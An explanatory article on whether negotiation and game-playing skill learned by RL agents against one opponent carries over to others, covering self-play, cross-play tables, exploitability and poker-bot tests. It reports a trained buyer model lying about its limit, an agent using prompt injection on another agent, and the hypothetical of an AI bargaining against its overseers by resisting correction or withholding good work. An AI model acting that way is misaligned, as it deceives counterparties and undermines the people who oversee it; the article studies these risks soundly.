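# Does competitive skill learned against one opponent transfer to other opponents?

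## What it would mean for competitive skill to transfer

An AI agent that learns to win against one opponent may have learned to compete in general, or it may only have learned that opponent's habits. Its skill transfers to the extent that it still does well when the opponent, the side it plays, or the game changes. Researchers have studied this mostly in games such as poker, Go and rock-paper-scissors, where scores are easy to compare.

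Whether skill transfers has become a practical question because AI agents now bargain for people and companies, and these agents cannot have trained with everyone they will meet. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents running on Claude, the company's language model, traded the belongings of 69 employees and struck 186 deals without human intervention. Companies already let agents negotiate supplier contracts, as PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports. Anthropic has also been asking law firms how an agent should represent a person negotiating over goods or a salary, according to a Financial Times story cited in Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026).

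Some people fear that an AI trained to bargain hard could use the same skill against its overseers, the people or systems with the authority to instruct, check, correct or stop it. For example, it might talk them out of correcting it, or hold back good work until they loosen their control.

### How an agent learns to compete

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and in current systems it is usually a trained neural network. Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) explains that if the other players never change, they are effectively part of the environment, and the learner faces an ordinary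 single-agent problem. The best response to a given opponent is the policy that scores highest against it. RL against a fixed opponent pushes the agent towards that best response and does not reward it for playing well against anyone else.

The usual remedy is self-play, in which the agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached a superhuman level in chess and Go this way.

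How well self-play works depends on the kind of game. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Most negotiations are general-sum games, in which both sides can gain or lose together. A buyer who would pay up to $50 and a seller who would take $30 both gain from any price in between, and both lose if the talks collapse. They bargain over how to split the $20 gap, and the part each side captures is its surplus share.

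A language model can learn from the outcome of a whole conversation in much the same way. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, to buy products from a dataset of Amazon prices. The seller was the same model without the training. The buyer had a private budget B and the seller a private cost C, and neither saw the other's limit. On each turn the buyer wrote some reasoning, which the software removed before the seller saw the turn, then a message, then a formal move such as an offer or an acceptance. A deal at price P gave the buyer the reward

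R = (B − P) / |B − C|

With a budget of $50, a cost of $30 and a price of $35, R is 0.75, the buyer's share of the surplus. Failing to reach a deal gave a reward of 0, and an offer above the budget ended the conversation with a reward of −1. The software also blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer could not profit from the seller making that mistake.

To turn the single reward at the end of a conversation into changes throughout a network, Liu and colleagues used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization. The model produces several conversations from the same starting point. The algorithm compares each conversation's reward with those of the rest of the group, then makes the text of the better conversations more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable.

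The model received no instructions on how to haggle. Early in training, its opening offers fell quickly, until sellers walked away so often that the reward stopped improving. It then raised its opening offers a little, and later lowered them again while still closing about 90% of the possible deals. On one product, with a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and jumped to $56 on its second turn. The trained model opened at $10 and settled at $30 after telling the seller it could "go no higher". That claim was false, but the reward formula includes only the price, the budget and the cost, so it neither penalizes nor directly rewards false statements.

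Sellers differ in how low an opening offer they will accept without walking away. So the trained buyer may have learned something about haggling in general, or it may have learned where Qwen3-30B gives in. We can't tell which from its score against Qwen3-30B.

### Rock-paper-scissors

A much smaller game puts numbers on the difference. Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and suppose the agent trains against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper earns

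½ × (+1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = +0.25

a round. Always playing rock earns 0 and always playing scissors earns −0.25, so paper is the best response, and a flawless RL algorithm would find it. Now put the same policy in front of somebody who always plays scissors. It loses every round.

The uniform mixture plays each move at random with probability 1/3. It wins, ties and loses equally often against any opponent, so it earns 0 on average. There are also policies in between, such as one that plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3.

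| Policy | Against the training opponent | Against always-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |
| Rock ⅓, paper ⅔ | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| Uniform mixture | 0 | 0 |

With each step up the table, the agent earns more from the opponent it knows and risks more against one it doesn't. An agent that plays the uniform mixture is safe against unfamiliar opponents, though it would be odd to say that it has learned anything about them.

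### What the minimax guarantee promises

The uniform mixture is safe because it is an equilibrium policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone, and in rock-paper-scissors the only one has both players mixing uniformly. For two-player zero-sum games in general, write A for the table of the agent's payoffs, x for the probabilities with which the agent picks its moves and y for the opponent's. The agent's average payoff is then xᵀAy, and the value of the game is

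v = maxₓ minᵧ xᵀAy

The value v is the most the agent can secure against the opponent's most damaging reply. By the minimax guarantee, an equilibrium policy earns at least v on average against any opponent. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, a 2022 paper on computing such equilibria, defines a policy's exploitability as how far its worst-case payoff falls below v. The exploitability of always-paper is 1.

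*Student of Games* (2021) describes the property as "perfect defence", and the theorem covers only defence. Against the opponent who overplays rock, a player could win an average of 0.25 a round, but the uniform mixture only breaks even. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, since every move does equally well against uniform play. In games with plainly bad moves, an equilibrium policy can win when the opponent blunders, but it does not adapt to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses.

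The guarantee holds only if there are exactly two players with strictly opposed payoffs, the agent plays a true equilibrium policy, and the opponent cannot predict the agent's random choices. With more players, it can fail even in toy games. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) tested several kinds of self-play on two simple symmetric zero-sum games with more than two players, and none could reliably avoid a loss in the worst case, even though the opponents did not adapt.

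Dropping the zero-sum condition weakens these guarantees more. Suppose two players each demand a share of $10. Each gets what it demanded if the demands total at most $10, and otherwise both get nothing. One player demanding $7 and the other $3 is an equilibrium, whichever player demands the $7. Two agents that each learned to demand $7 in separate training runs will get nothing when they meet. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, because policies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when combined. The worst-case guarantee is also useless here, because the other player can always demand the full $10, which leaves an agent with nothing whatever it demands.

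Even where the theorem applies, practical training only approximates an equilibrium. Self-play provably converges to one in zero-sum games where both players see everything, according to the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but it can cycle when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors, where each player moves without seeing the other's choice, an agent that best-responds to its latest copy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and at every stage some move always beats it. Averaging its policies over the whole cycle solves the problem in this game, but not in every game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) constructs a case in which the average policy is also highly exploitable. In large games, training also visits only some of the situations that can arise, and an unfamiliar opponent may steer play into the others.

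### Four kinds of transfer

The trained buyer is a convenient case for separating four things that people may mean by transfer.

Transfer to new opponents keeps the game and the role and changes only the other player. Skill transfers in this sense if the buyer does as well against another company's model or against a person. Some tactics clearly would not carry over to a person. Colliander mentions a study by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, covering more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one agent tried to extract private information through prompt injection, planting text that the other agent might obey as an instruction. A human seller would have no reason to obey it. But the new opponents may often be other agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says it is plausible that dealings between agents will come to outnumber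 those that involve people.

Transfer to the other role would mean that an agent trained as a buyer can also bargain well as a seller. The buyer practiced only one side, and the very low opening offers that earned it reward would work badly for a seller. This is mostly not a problem in chess, because self-play can use one policy for both sides and re-encode the board for whichever side it is playing.

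Transfer to other games or tasks means applying the skill where the rules or payoffs are different, for example going from negotiating the price of a lamp to negotiating a lease with a dozen clauses, or from a board game to mathematics problems. The minimax guarantee does not apply here, because an equilibrium is defined for a particular game.

Transfer from a bargaining opponent to someone with authority over the agent would be transfer to a different kind of relationship. The seller in Liu and colleagues' experiment could make an offer, accept, reject or quit. An overseer can check the agent's claims against records, rewrite its instructions, retrain it or shut it down. Agents already in use deal with both kinds of party. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that users of Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, review the items and the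 total before approving each purchase, though OpenAI wants the agents to have more control eventually. An agent's success in getting a shop to change its price is no evidence that it can influence the person who approves the payment.

### Average and worst case, ability and propensity

An average score depends on who is in the pool. If always-paper plays ten opponents, nine of them the rock-heavy player it trained against and one who always plays scissors, it averages +0.125 a round. If the opponents instead study the policy before choosing their moves, it averages −1. The buyer's mean reward also varied with the opponent, from 0.77 against a seller with neutral instructions to 0.12 against one told to refuse nearly every offer. The 0.12 is the lowest score among the three hostile personas the researchers wrote, not the worst case over all possible sellers.

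Whether average or worst-case performance matters more depends on whether anyone is looking for weaknesses. A purchasing agent that deals with ordinary shops can be judged by its average result. The Claude-based shopkeeper in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) could not, because its customers were employees who amused themselves by goading it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

The shopkeeper may have lost because it did not know how to hold a price or because it was too eager to please. The first explanation concerns ability, or what an agent can do, and the second concerns propensity, or what it tends to do. The losses alone do not show which is right. Training on outcomes can change ability and propensity at once. Liu and colleagues' buyer went from a mean reward of 0.01 to 0.77, and they observe that untrained models often put reaching an agreement ahead of getting a good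 price. If so, part of the gain may come from a new willingness to push for a better price, which could transfer to other settings differently from any new ability.

Anthropic's market experiments partly separate skill from temperament by varying the model and the instructions independently. In Project Deal, the stronger model, Opus, got $2.68 more than the weaker Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, while instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books for staff in six offices, also found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Colliander reports that ruthless instructions added 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that moving from Haiku to Opus added about six times as much. The separation is rough because a stronger model may also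 differ in temperament. Both experiments also sent the agents into a market to trade, so they don't show how readily an agent would start bargaining without being asked.

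## Measuring the loss against opponents not met in training

The simplest check on a trained agent is to measure how much its score drops against held-out opponents, which are reserved for testing and never used in training. An easy way to get such an opponent is to rerun the same training method from scratch with different random numbers. This produces an agent of roughly similar ability that the first agent has never played.

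### Cross-play tables

Lanctot and colleagues built a table on this idea. They trained two agents together, then repeated the whole run several times, changing only the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Each run left them with one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. They had every player 1 policy play 100 episodes with every player 2 policy and entered the average score, with both players' rewards added together, in a square grid. Pairs that trained together sit on the diagonal. All the other cells are cross-play, matches between agents that trained separately. If D is the average of the diagonal and O the average of the other cells, the proportional loss is

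(D − O) / D

The $10 demand game, in which incompatible demands leave both players with nothing, makes a small example. Suppose three training runs settle on three different ways of splitting the money. The combined payoffs are then:

| | Player 2 from run A (demands $3) | Player 2 from run B (demands $5) | Player 2 from run C (demands $7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run A (demands $7) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
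| Player 1 from run B (demands $5) | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Player 1 from run C (demands $3) | 6 | 8 | 10 |

D is 10 and O is about 3.67, so the loss is 63%. Every agent here already plays a best response to its own training partner, so training longer with that partner would not reduce the loss.

The agents in the actual experiments moved around small grid worlds, seeing 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, which sends the victim back to a starting point but costs it nothing. In gathering, the agents pick up apples for a point each, and the apples reappear at a fixed rate. In pathfind, both agents score when both have reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues trained independent learners, agents that treat each other as part of the scenery, and got these results:

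| Game | D | O | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

An agent loses no points when tagged, so the fall from 30 to 20 means that two agents that had not trained together made a third fewer tags in total than two that had. It does not mean that one was beating the other. The likely explanation is that each agent had learned where its training partner tended to go. An agent sees a smaller part of a larger map, so it has to rely more on such expectations, which fail with an unfamiliar agent. In contrast, an apple is worth the same whoever else is around, and an efficient way of collecting apples stays efficient next to almost any other agent. Lanctot and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that gathering and pathfind presumably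 need no coordination. They cut the loss on the largest laser tag map to 15% by training against a mixture of policies.

*Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures how much an agent's reward depends on the other player. Its "level of influence" is the mutual information between the agent's reward and the other player's policy, with the agent's own policy held fixed. This is how much you learn about the agent's likely reward by finding out whom it is playing, and it is zero when the opponent makes no difference. The paper gives the example of driving, where other cars' habits matter much more at a roundabout than on a highway. In its grid games, agents benefited more from training with varied partners when the level of influence was higher.

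A cross-play loss near zero can mean that the agent plays well against unfamiliar opponents or that those opponents hardly affect its score. The second may be true of the gathering agents, and their 0.3% loss would then be weak evidence of how they would do at laser tag.

The table also needs changing for zero-sum games, because the two players' rewards always add up to zero, which makes every cell zero. Lanctot and colleagues' general version helps by keeping a separate table for each player, but whatever the player 1 policies lose by facing unfamiliar opponents, the player 2 policies gain, so in chess, for example, agents cannot all do worse against unfamiliar opponents. Finding a transfer failure in a zero-sum game therefore requires following a particular agent from one opponent to another.

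### An air-hockey specialist

Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this loss with simulated robot arms. One agent trained only against a baseline controller that the organizers of a robot air-hockey competition had supplied for entrants to practice against. A second agent, with the same algorithm and settings, trained by self-play against a changing pool of up to 25 opponents. The pool initially contained the baseline and earlier agents that had learned aggressive, defensive and balanced styles.

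Over 20 matches, the specialist beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1. Against the self-play agent, it lost by an average of 14.3 to 0.7. The algorithm does much of its learning on sequences it generates with a learned model of the game. Orsula had hypothesized that the randomness in these sequences might prepare an agent for unfamiliar styles, but the loss to the self-play agent counts against this.

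Judged by results against the baseline, the specialist was much stronger than the self-play agent and should have been the favorite. It scored 14.5 goals against the baseline, while the self-play agent won by only 6.1 to 0.2. The specialist's loss is therefore hard to explain by the self-play agent being a better player in general, and a good part of the specialist's 14.5 goals must have come from something peculiar to the baseline. How the specialist would do against other entrants' controllers is less clear, because Orsula reports one agent of each kind and a single unfamiliar opponent.

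### The gap between training and deployment reward

Companies that train agents to sell or negotiate face the same problem with many unfamiliar counterparties at once. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, a paper from ByteDance on such agents, define the gap as

Δ = J_train − J_deploy

where J_train is the agent's average reward with its training counterparty and J_deploy is its average reward over the counterparties it meets in use. They also rewrite the gap in a form that shows where it comes from. For each possible dialogue τ, let w(τ) be how many times likelier that dialogue is in deployment than in training. The agent's policy is the same in both settings, so only the counterparty's replies affect w. Then

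Δ = Cov(R(τ), 1 − w(τ))

with the covariance taken over training dialogues. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so the gap is positive when the dialogues that earned the most in training are the ones that become rarer in deployment.

Suppose that the training seller has a quirk: it sometimes drops to its lowest price if the buyer repeats the same offer three times. Half of the training dialogues exploit the quirk and earn a reward of 1. The other half earn 0.4. The average training reward is

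½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.70

If only 10% of deployment dialogues show the quirk, the average becomes

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46

and the gap is 0.24. The covariance gives the same answer. Quirk dialogues went from 50% to 10%, so their w is 0.2, and the others went from 50% to 90%, so theirs is 1.8. The values of 1 − w are therefore 0.8 and −0.8, which average to zero. Rewards differ from their mean of 0.70 by +0.3 and −0.3, and

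½ × 0.3 × 0.8 + ½ × (−0.3) × (−0.8) = 0.24

The agent behaved the same way in both settings. It got worse results because its best dialogues depended on a habit that few other sellers have.

The identity holds only if the training counterparty has a nonzero chance of producing every reply that a deployment counterparty might give. (Wang and colleagues state the reverse condition, which is not enough because replies that never occur in training would drop out of the calculation.) A language model that samples from its full vocabulary technically meets the condition, since it gives every string of text some tiny probability. But w is the product of the ratios for every reply in the conversation, so it can become enormous for dialogues that training would almost never produce, and nobody can calculate it for a human customer. The covariance helps explain the gap, but measuring the gap still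 requires running the agent with held-out counterparties.

The formula also doesn't separate a buyer that exploits a quirk of its training seller from one that meets tougher sellers in deployment. If the training seller had no quirk and were simply generous in half of its conversations, while most sellers in deployment were stingy, every number above would be the same, including the gap of 0.24. Yet the buyer might be getting the best price that anyone could get from a stingy seller.

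### Ratings and cycles

J_deploy is an average over opponents, and so, in effect, is the most common summary of competitive skill, the Elo rating. Elo gives every player a number r and predicts that player i beats player j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

An Elo lead of 200 points means an expected win rate of about 76%, whoever the two players are. This assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Skill is not transitive in rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beats paper. All three get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between rock and paper, although paper always wins.

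Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, found a circle of this kind among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used a network to evaluate positions won 70% of its games against a version that used a network to propose moves. The move-proposing version won every game against another program, Zen, which won 60% of its games against the position-evaluating version. Elo ratings calculated for these three programs and five others gave the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. When Balduzzi and colleagues added two numbers to each program's rating to describe its style, the new predictions gave the right favorite in all three pairings.

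Circles also occur among agents trained with current methods. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, trained agents to play a two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Among the 20 best agents, 15% of all possible trios formed a circle, in which the first agent beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. If coin tosses decided every pairing, a quarter of trios would form circles. Some of the 15% may be noise, because the best agents are closely matched and luck matters so much. Rankings also depended on the scoring rule. In a tournament of 50 agents, one came first by games won and eighth by number of opponents beaten. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) describes circles among language models playing board games.

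Single ratings are still standard for language models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle rank models on ten games, from chess to bargaining, with one Elo-style rating that weights every game equally. They also publish a rating for each game, which shows whether a model is good at poker and bad at chess. But a rating for one game can't show that a model beats most poker players and always loses to a particular type.

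### Splitting a game into transitive and cyclic parts

How much of an agent's record reflects general strength, and how much reflects whom it happened to play? Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show that there is always a way to divide the two. Write φ(v, w) for agent v's margin over agent w, which is the negative of w's margin over v. Let f(v) be v's average margin against the whole population. Then

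φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

The bracketed term is the transitive part, a difference between two ratings. The remainder, c, is the cyclic part. For every agent, c averages to zero over the population, so an agent's gains through c against some opponents are offset by losses against others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that this is the only division with these properties for a given population.

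The air-hockey scores are enough to try this out. Counting each agent's match with itself as a draw, the average goal margins are +6.5 for the self-play agent, +0.3 for the specialist and −6.8 for the baseline. Subtracting these ratings from each other gives the transitive part of each result:

| Match | Actual margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent against specialist | +13.6 | +6.2 | +7.4 |
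| Specialist against baseline | +14.4 | +7.0 | +7.4 |
| Baseline against self-play agent | −5.9 | −13.3 | +7.4 |

The goal margins among these three agents include a rock-paper-scissors component of 7.4 goals in every match, which accounts for about half of the specialist's margin over the baseline. This component isn't visible from wins and losses alone, because the self-play agent beat both of the others and the specialist beat the baseline.

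Balduzzi and colleagues point out that in a purely transitive game, improving against one opponent means improving by the same amount against all of them, so the choice of training opponent makes no difference to which policy is best. In practice, an agent training against a very weak opponent would soon win every game and have nothing left to learn from. In a purely cyclic game, any gain against one opponent is offset by worse results against others. Most games combine transitive and cyclic elements.

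The division into transitive and cyclic parts depends on which agents are in the population. With only the specialist and the baseline, the ratings would be +7.2 and −7.2, the cyclic part would be zero, and the game would look perfectly transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues similarly warn that an agent that seems plainly inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members have not been tested yet, just as rock would seem like a bad move to anyone who had seen only rock and paper.

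Their definition of transitive is also stricter than the everyday one, because it requires the margins to add up. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, prove that Elo can fail even in some simple games that are transitive in the everyday sense. A nonzero cyclic part therefore shows that ratings alone cannot reproduce the results, but it does not prove that any agents beat each other in a circle.

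### Why cycles are most common at middling skill

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that the strategies in games people play for enjoyment typically form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, with the best strategies at the top, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of that skill beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play extremely well and few ways to lose to everybody, since that takes some skill too. It is wide in the middle because there are a great many ways to be mediocre, each with different strengths and weaknesses.

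"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can contain very long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose that each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves while either can still win. Then, for any table of which of 2ⁿ strategies beats which, the game contains strategies that produce those results. Each strategy first encodes its own number in its moves and reads its opponent's number in the same way. Both then look up the result in the table and play it out, with one losing on purpose if necessary. The table can therefore be a single cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies. Tic-tac-toe has room for 5.58 bits, or 47 strategies. Go has room for at least 1,000 bits, and so for a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

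No sensible player would use these strategies, and the proof does not show that circles become rare near the top. Czarnecki and colleagues tested whether they do in experiments on nine games. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 players each by running search programs at many strengths and with different random seeds, and they included some players that tried to lose. They then sorted the players into layers. The first layer consisted of the players that a Nash equilibrium over the whole set would use. They removed those players, computed an equilibrium for the rest to get the second layer, and repeated this until no players were left. A layer's position measures skill, and its size measures how many styles counter one another at that level. In all nine games, the layers were largest in the middle. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) applied a similar method to games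 between people and found the most non-transitivity among players rated between 1300 and 1700, well below master level.

A half-trained agent needs to be tested against a wider range of opponents than a very strong one, because at a middling level, beating one opponent is weak evidence that the agent will beat another with the same rating.

Some games do not have this shape. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide limited forces among several battlefields, the layers kept growing with skill because a strong player has to mix over more and more allocations. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that this is why people rarely play such games for fun. Their account also covers only two-player zero-sum games, so it gives no reason to expect that expert negotiators, whose game is general-sum, differ from one another less than novices do in which opponents they do well against.

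### Choosing held-out opponents

Agents in a cross-play table have not met in training, but they come from the same algorithm, the same type of network and the same amount of training, so they may share weaknesses that never show up when they play each other. In one of Ananda Kumar's training recipes, agents regularly faced fixed outside opponents as well as copies of themselves. These agents were the hardest to beat for every outside opponent tested, whether a random player, a rule-based program or one of two language models. But in a playoff among 20 trained agents, they finished 17.7th on average, so the recipe's ranking depended heavily on the opponents.

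Wang and colleagues test against held-out counterparties that share no parameters, prompts or reward logic with any system used in training, which is a stricter separation than changing the random seed. This excludes the opponents most similar to those in training, though language models from two companies may still have learned similar habits from similar text.

The next problem is testing against too few opponents, which playing more games against them does not solve. Orsula's 20 matches against the baseline, which took five hours of play, establish the score against only that opponent. Suppose one in ten of the opponents an agent will meet can beat it easily. Three test opponents drawn at random would include none of these 73% of the time, and 20 would include none 12% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested against few counterparties and that a broader pool would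 strengthen their claim.

Adding near-copies of the same opponent does not help either, and it distorts the average. In a pool of one paper player and one scissors player, a rock player averages 0. Adding a second scissors player raises the average to +1/3, though the rock player plays exactly as before. In a 2018 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a remedy. It treats the choice of opponent as a game, finds the equilibrium that spreads weight most evenly, and weights each opponent accordingly. The two scissors players would then share the weight that one had before.

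*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used Nash averaging to pick a test set from ten teams of agents trained in different ways. Only three teams received any weight, and their results against one another were non-transitive. This avoided redundancy but left the other seven teams out of the test. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) similarly criticizes Nash averaging because it may judge agents on very few tasks when there are plenty of data on others. If real customers mostly resemble the opponents with zero weight, a plain average over a realistic sample would be a better guide.

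A score can drop against a new opponent even if the skill transfers, because the opponent may be harder for everyone or may have had the better seat. To control for the seat, Plomecka and colleagues can replay a match with the seats swapped and the same random seed. Controlling for the opponent's difficulty requires a reference score against the same opponent, ideally from an agent that trained against it. For example, Liu and colleagues' trained buyer got a mean reward of 0.12 from the seller that refused nearly every offer. Almost nothing was lost in transfer if a buyer trained specifically against that seller could get only 0.15, but most of the available reward was lost if it could get 0.60.

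## Searching for the opponent that beats the agent

A pool of held-out opponents may leave out the one that would beat the agent. Researchers can search for that opponent directly by freezing the finished agent, building a best response to it, and measuring how much the best response wins.

### Exploitability and NashConv

Calculating exploitability directly, as the gap between the value of a zero-sum game and a policy's worst-case payoff, requires the value of the game, which is generally as hard to compute as an optimal policy. A related measure called NashConv gets around this. For a set of policies π, one per player,

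NashConv(π) = Σᵢ [ maxₚ uᵢ(p, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ]

where uᵢ is player i's average payoff, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies, and p ranges over every policy that player i could use. Each bracket is what one player would gain by switching to a best response while the others carry on as before. NashConv adds up these gains, and it is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium.

Two rock-paper-scissors players who both always play paper tie every round. Either could switch to scissors and win every round, a gain of 1, so NashConv is 2. If one of them plays the uniform mixture instead, that player could still gain 1 by switching to scissors, but the paper player could gain nothing by switching, so NashConv falls to 1.

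In a zero-sum game, the uᵢ(π) terms add up to zero. NashConv is therefore what a best responder would win in the first seat plus what one would win in the second, and the value of the game cancels out, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*. They divide the sum by the number of players and call the result exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues use the same word for the undivided sum, so figures from two papers can differ by a factor of two for the same pair of policies.

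Outside zero-sum games, a NashConv of zero offers much less protection against new opponents. In the $10 demand game, demands of $7 and $3 have a NashConv of zero, but the player who demands $7 gets nothing against a stranger who also demands $7.

### Exact values in small games

To compute a best response exactly, software first collects the agent's move probabilities in every situation it could face. It then works backwards from the game's possible endings. On the agent's turns it averages over those probabilities, and on the responder's turns it picks the move with the highest expected payoff. Hidden cards complicate this, because the responder has to choose a single move for all the situations it cannot tell apart, weighting each by its probability given the agent's play. Letting the responder see the agent's cards would make the agent look more exploitable than it is.

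*NashDreamer* (2026) trains its agents using a learned model of the game but calculates their scores in this way on the true game, so errors in the model cannot inflate the scores. A library released with *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) can do this calculation for five larger benchmark games on ordinary computers, using a representation about 1,000 times more compact than the full tree of possible games.

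Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and calculating an agent's exploitability exactly is just about feasible. The no-limit version, in which players can bet any number of chips, has around 10¹⁶⁰, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers can only estimate exploitability in games that large.

### Poker bots that do worse than folding every hand

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested four programs that had entered the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Such programs solve a smaller version of the game, which groups similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes, and then match each real situation to the nearest one they have solved.

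The test opponent, called local best response, keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that the bot might hold. Whenever the bot acts, the software asks the bot's policy how likely that action would have been with each hand, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then looks one action ahead, assuming that nobody will bet again afterwards. If there are P chips in the pot and nothing to call, a bet of a chips is worth

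f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × a]

where f is the probability that the bot folds and w is the probability of beating the hands it would not fold. Suppose that the pot is 10 and that the test opponent would win 40% of the time if both players just checked, which is worth 4 chips. If the bot would fold 60% of its hands to a bet of 10, and the test opponent would beat the remaining hands only 25% of the time, the bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5. So it bets.

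Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on average, 1,000 in one seat and 500 in the other. The highest amounts that Lisý and Bowling's test opponent won were:

| Bot | Lost to local best response |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
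| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |

Against this opponent, each of these bots loses more than four times as much by playing normally as it would by folding every hand. Margins were under 24 in matches among the top three programs in the 2016 competition, so the tournament results would not have suggested a weakness this large. Most of the losses came from the way the bots grouped different hands together. Slumbot beat Act1 head to head but lost more than Act1 did to the test opponent.

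These figures are lower bounds, because the test opponent plays legal poker and so cannot win more than a true best response would. It can win much less. When Lisý and Bowling let it use 56 bet sizes from the start of each hand, it bet too much too early and took only 619 from Hyperborean 2013. When they made it wait until the third of the four betting rounds, it took 5,062. Against another bot, it lost 536 a hand when restricted to that bot's own betting options, although an exact best response with the same options would have won 90. This kind of test can therefore prove that an agent is exploitable but cannot prove that it is safe, and the lower figure for Act1 does not prove that Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot.

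*DeepStack* (2017), which describes a program that beat professional players, used local best response as a test because a tie between two programs can hide vast differences in exploitability. Much of poker evaluation is still head to head. *PokerSkill* (2026) names GTO Wizard as the state of the art. GTO Wizard beats Slumbot by 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand, about a twentieth of what local best response won from Slumbot's 2016 version. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) scores language models by the chips they earn against a set of standard programs, which doesn't measure how much a player who studied the models could win from them. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also reports exact exploitability, because scores against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents.

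### Training a best response

Local best response depends on poker-specific shortcuts. Timbers and colleagues proposed training the test opponent by ordinary RL against the frozen agent, a method that applies to almost any two-player zero-sum game. The test opponent learns in the style of AlphaZero, searching ahead through possible moves, and uses the frozen agent's policy to infer hidden cards.

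In small games, where the exact maximum could be computed, the trained exploiter won 93% of it against a trained agent in Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, and 97% in liar's dice. In Texas hold'em with four betting options, it won 99% of the maximum from a player who acts at random, compared with 65% for local best response. Against a player who always calls, the trained exploiter won only 69%, while local best response won 99% because it assumes that nobody bets again, which is exactly how this player behaves. It therefore makes sense to test an agent against more than one kind of opponent and report the highest score any of them achieves.

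Timbers and colleagues also played the trained Leduc agent against a nearly perfect equilibrium policy, which won only about 30% of what a best response would have won. Even an excellent held-out opponent can fail to expose most of an agent's weakness, because an equilibrium policy is not tailored to exploit a particular opponent.

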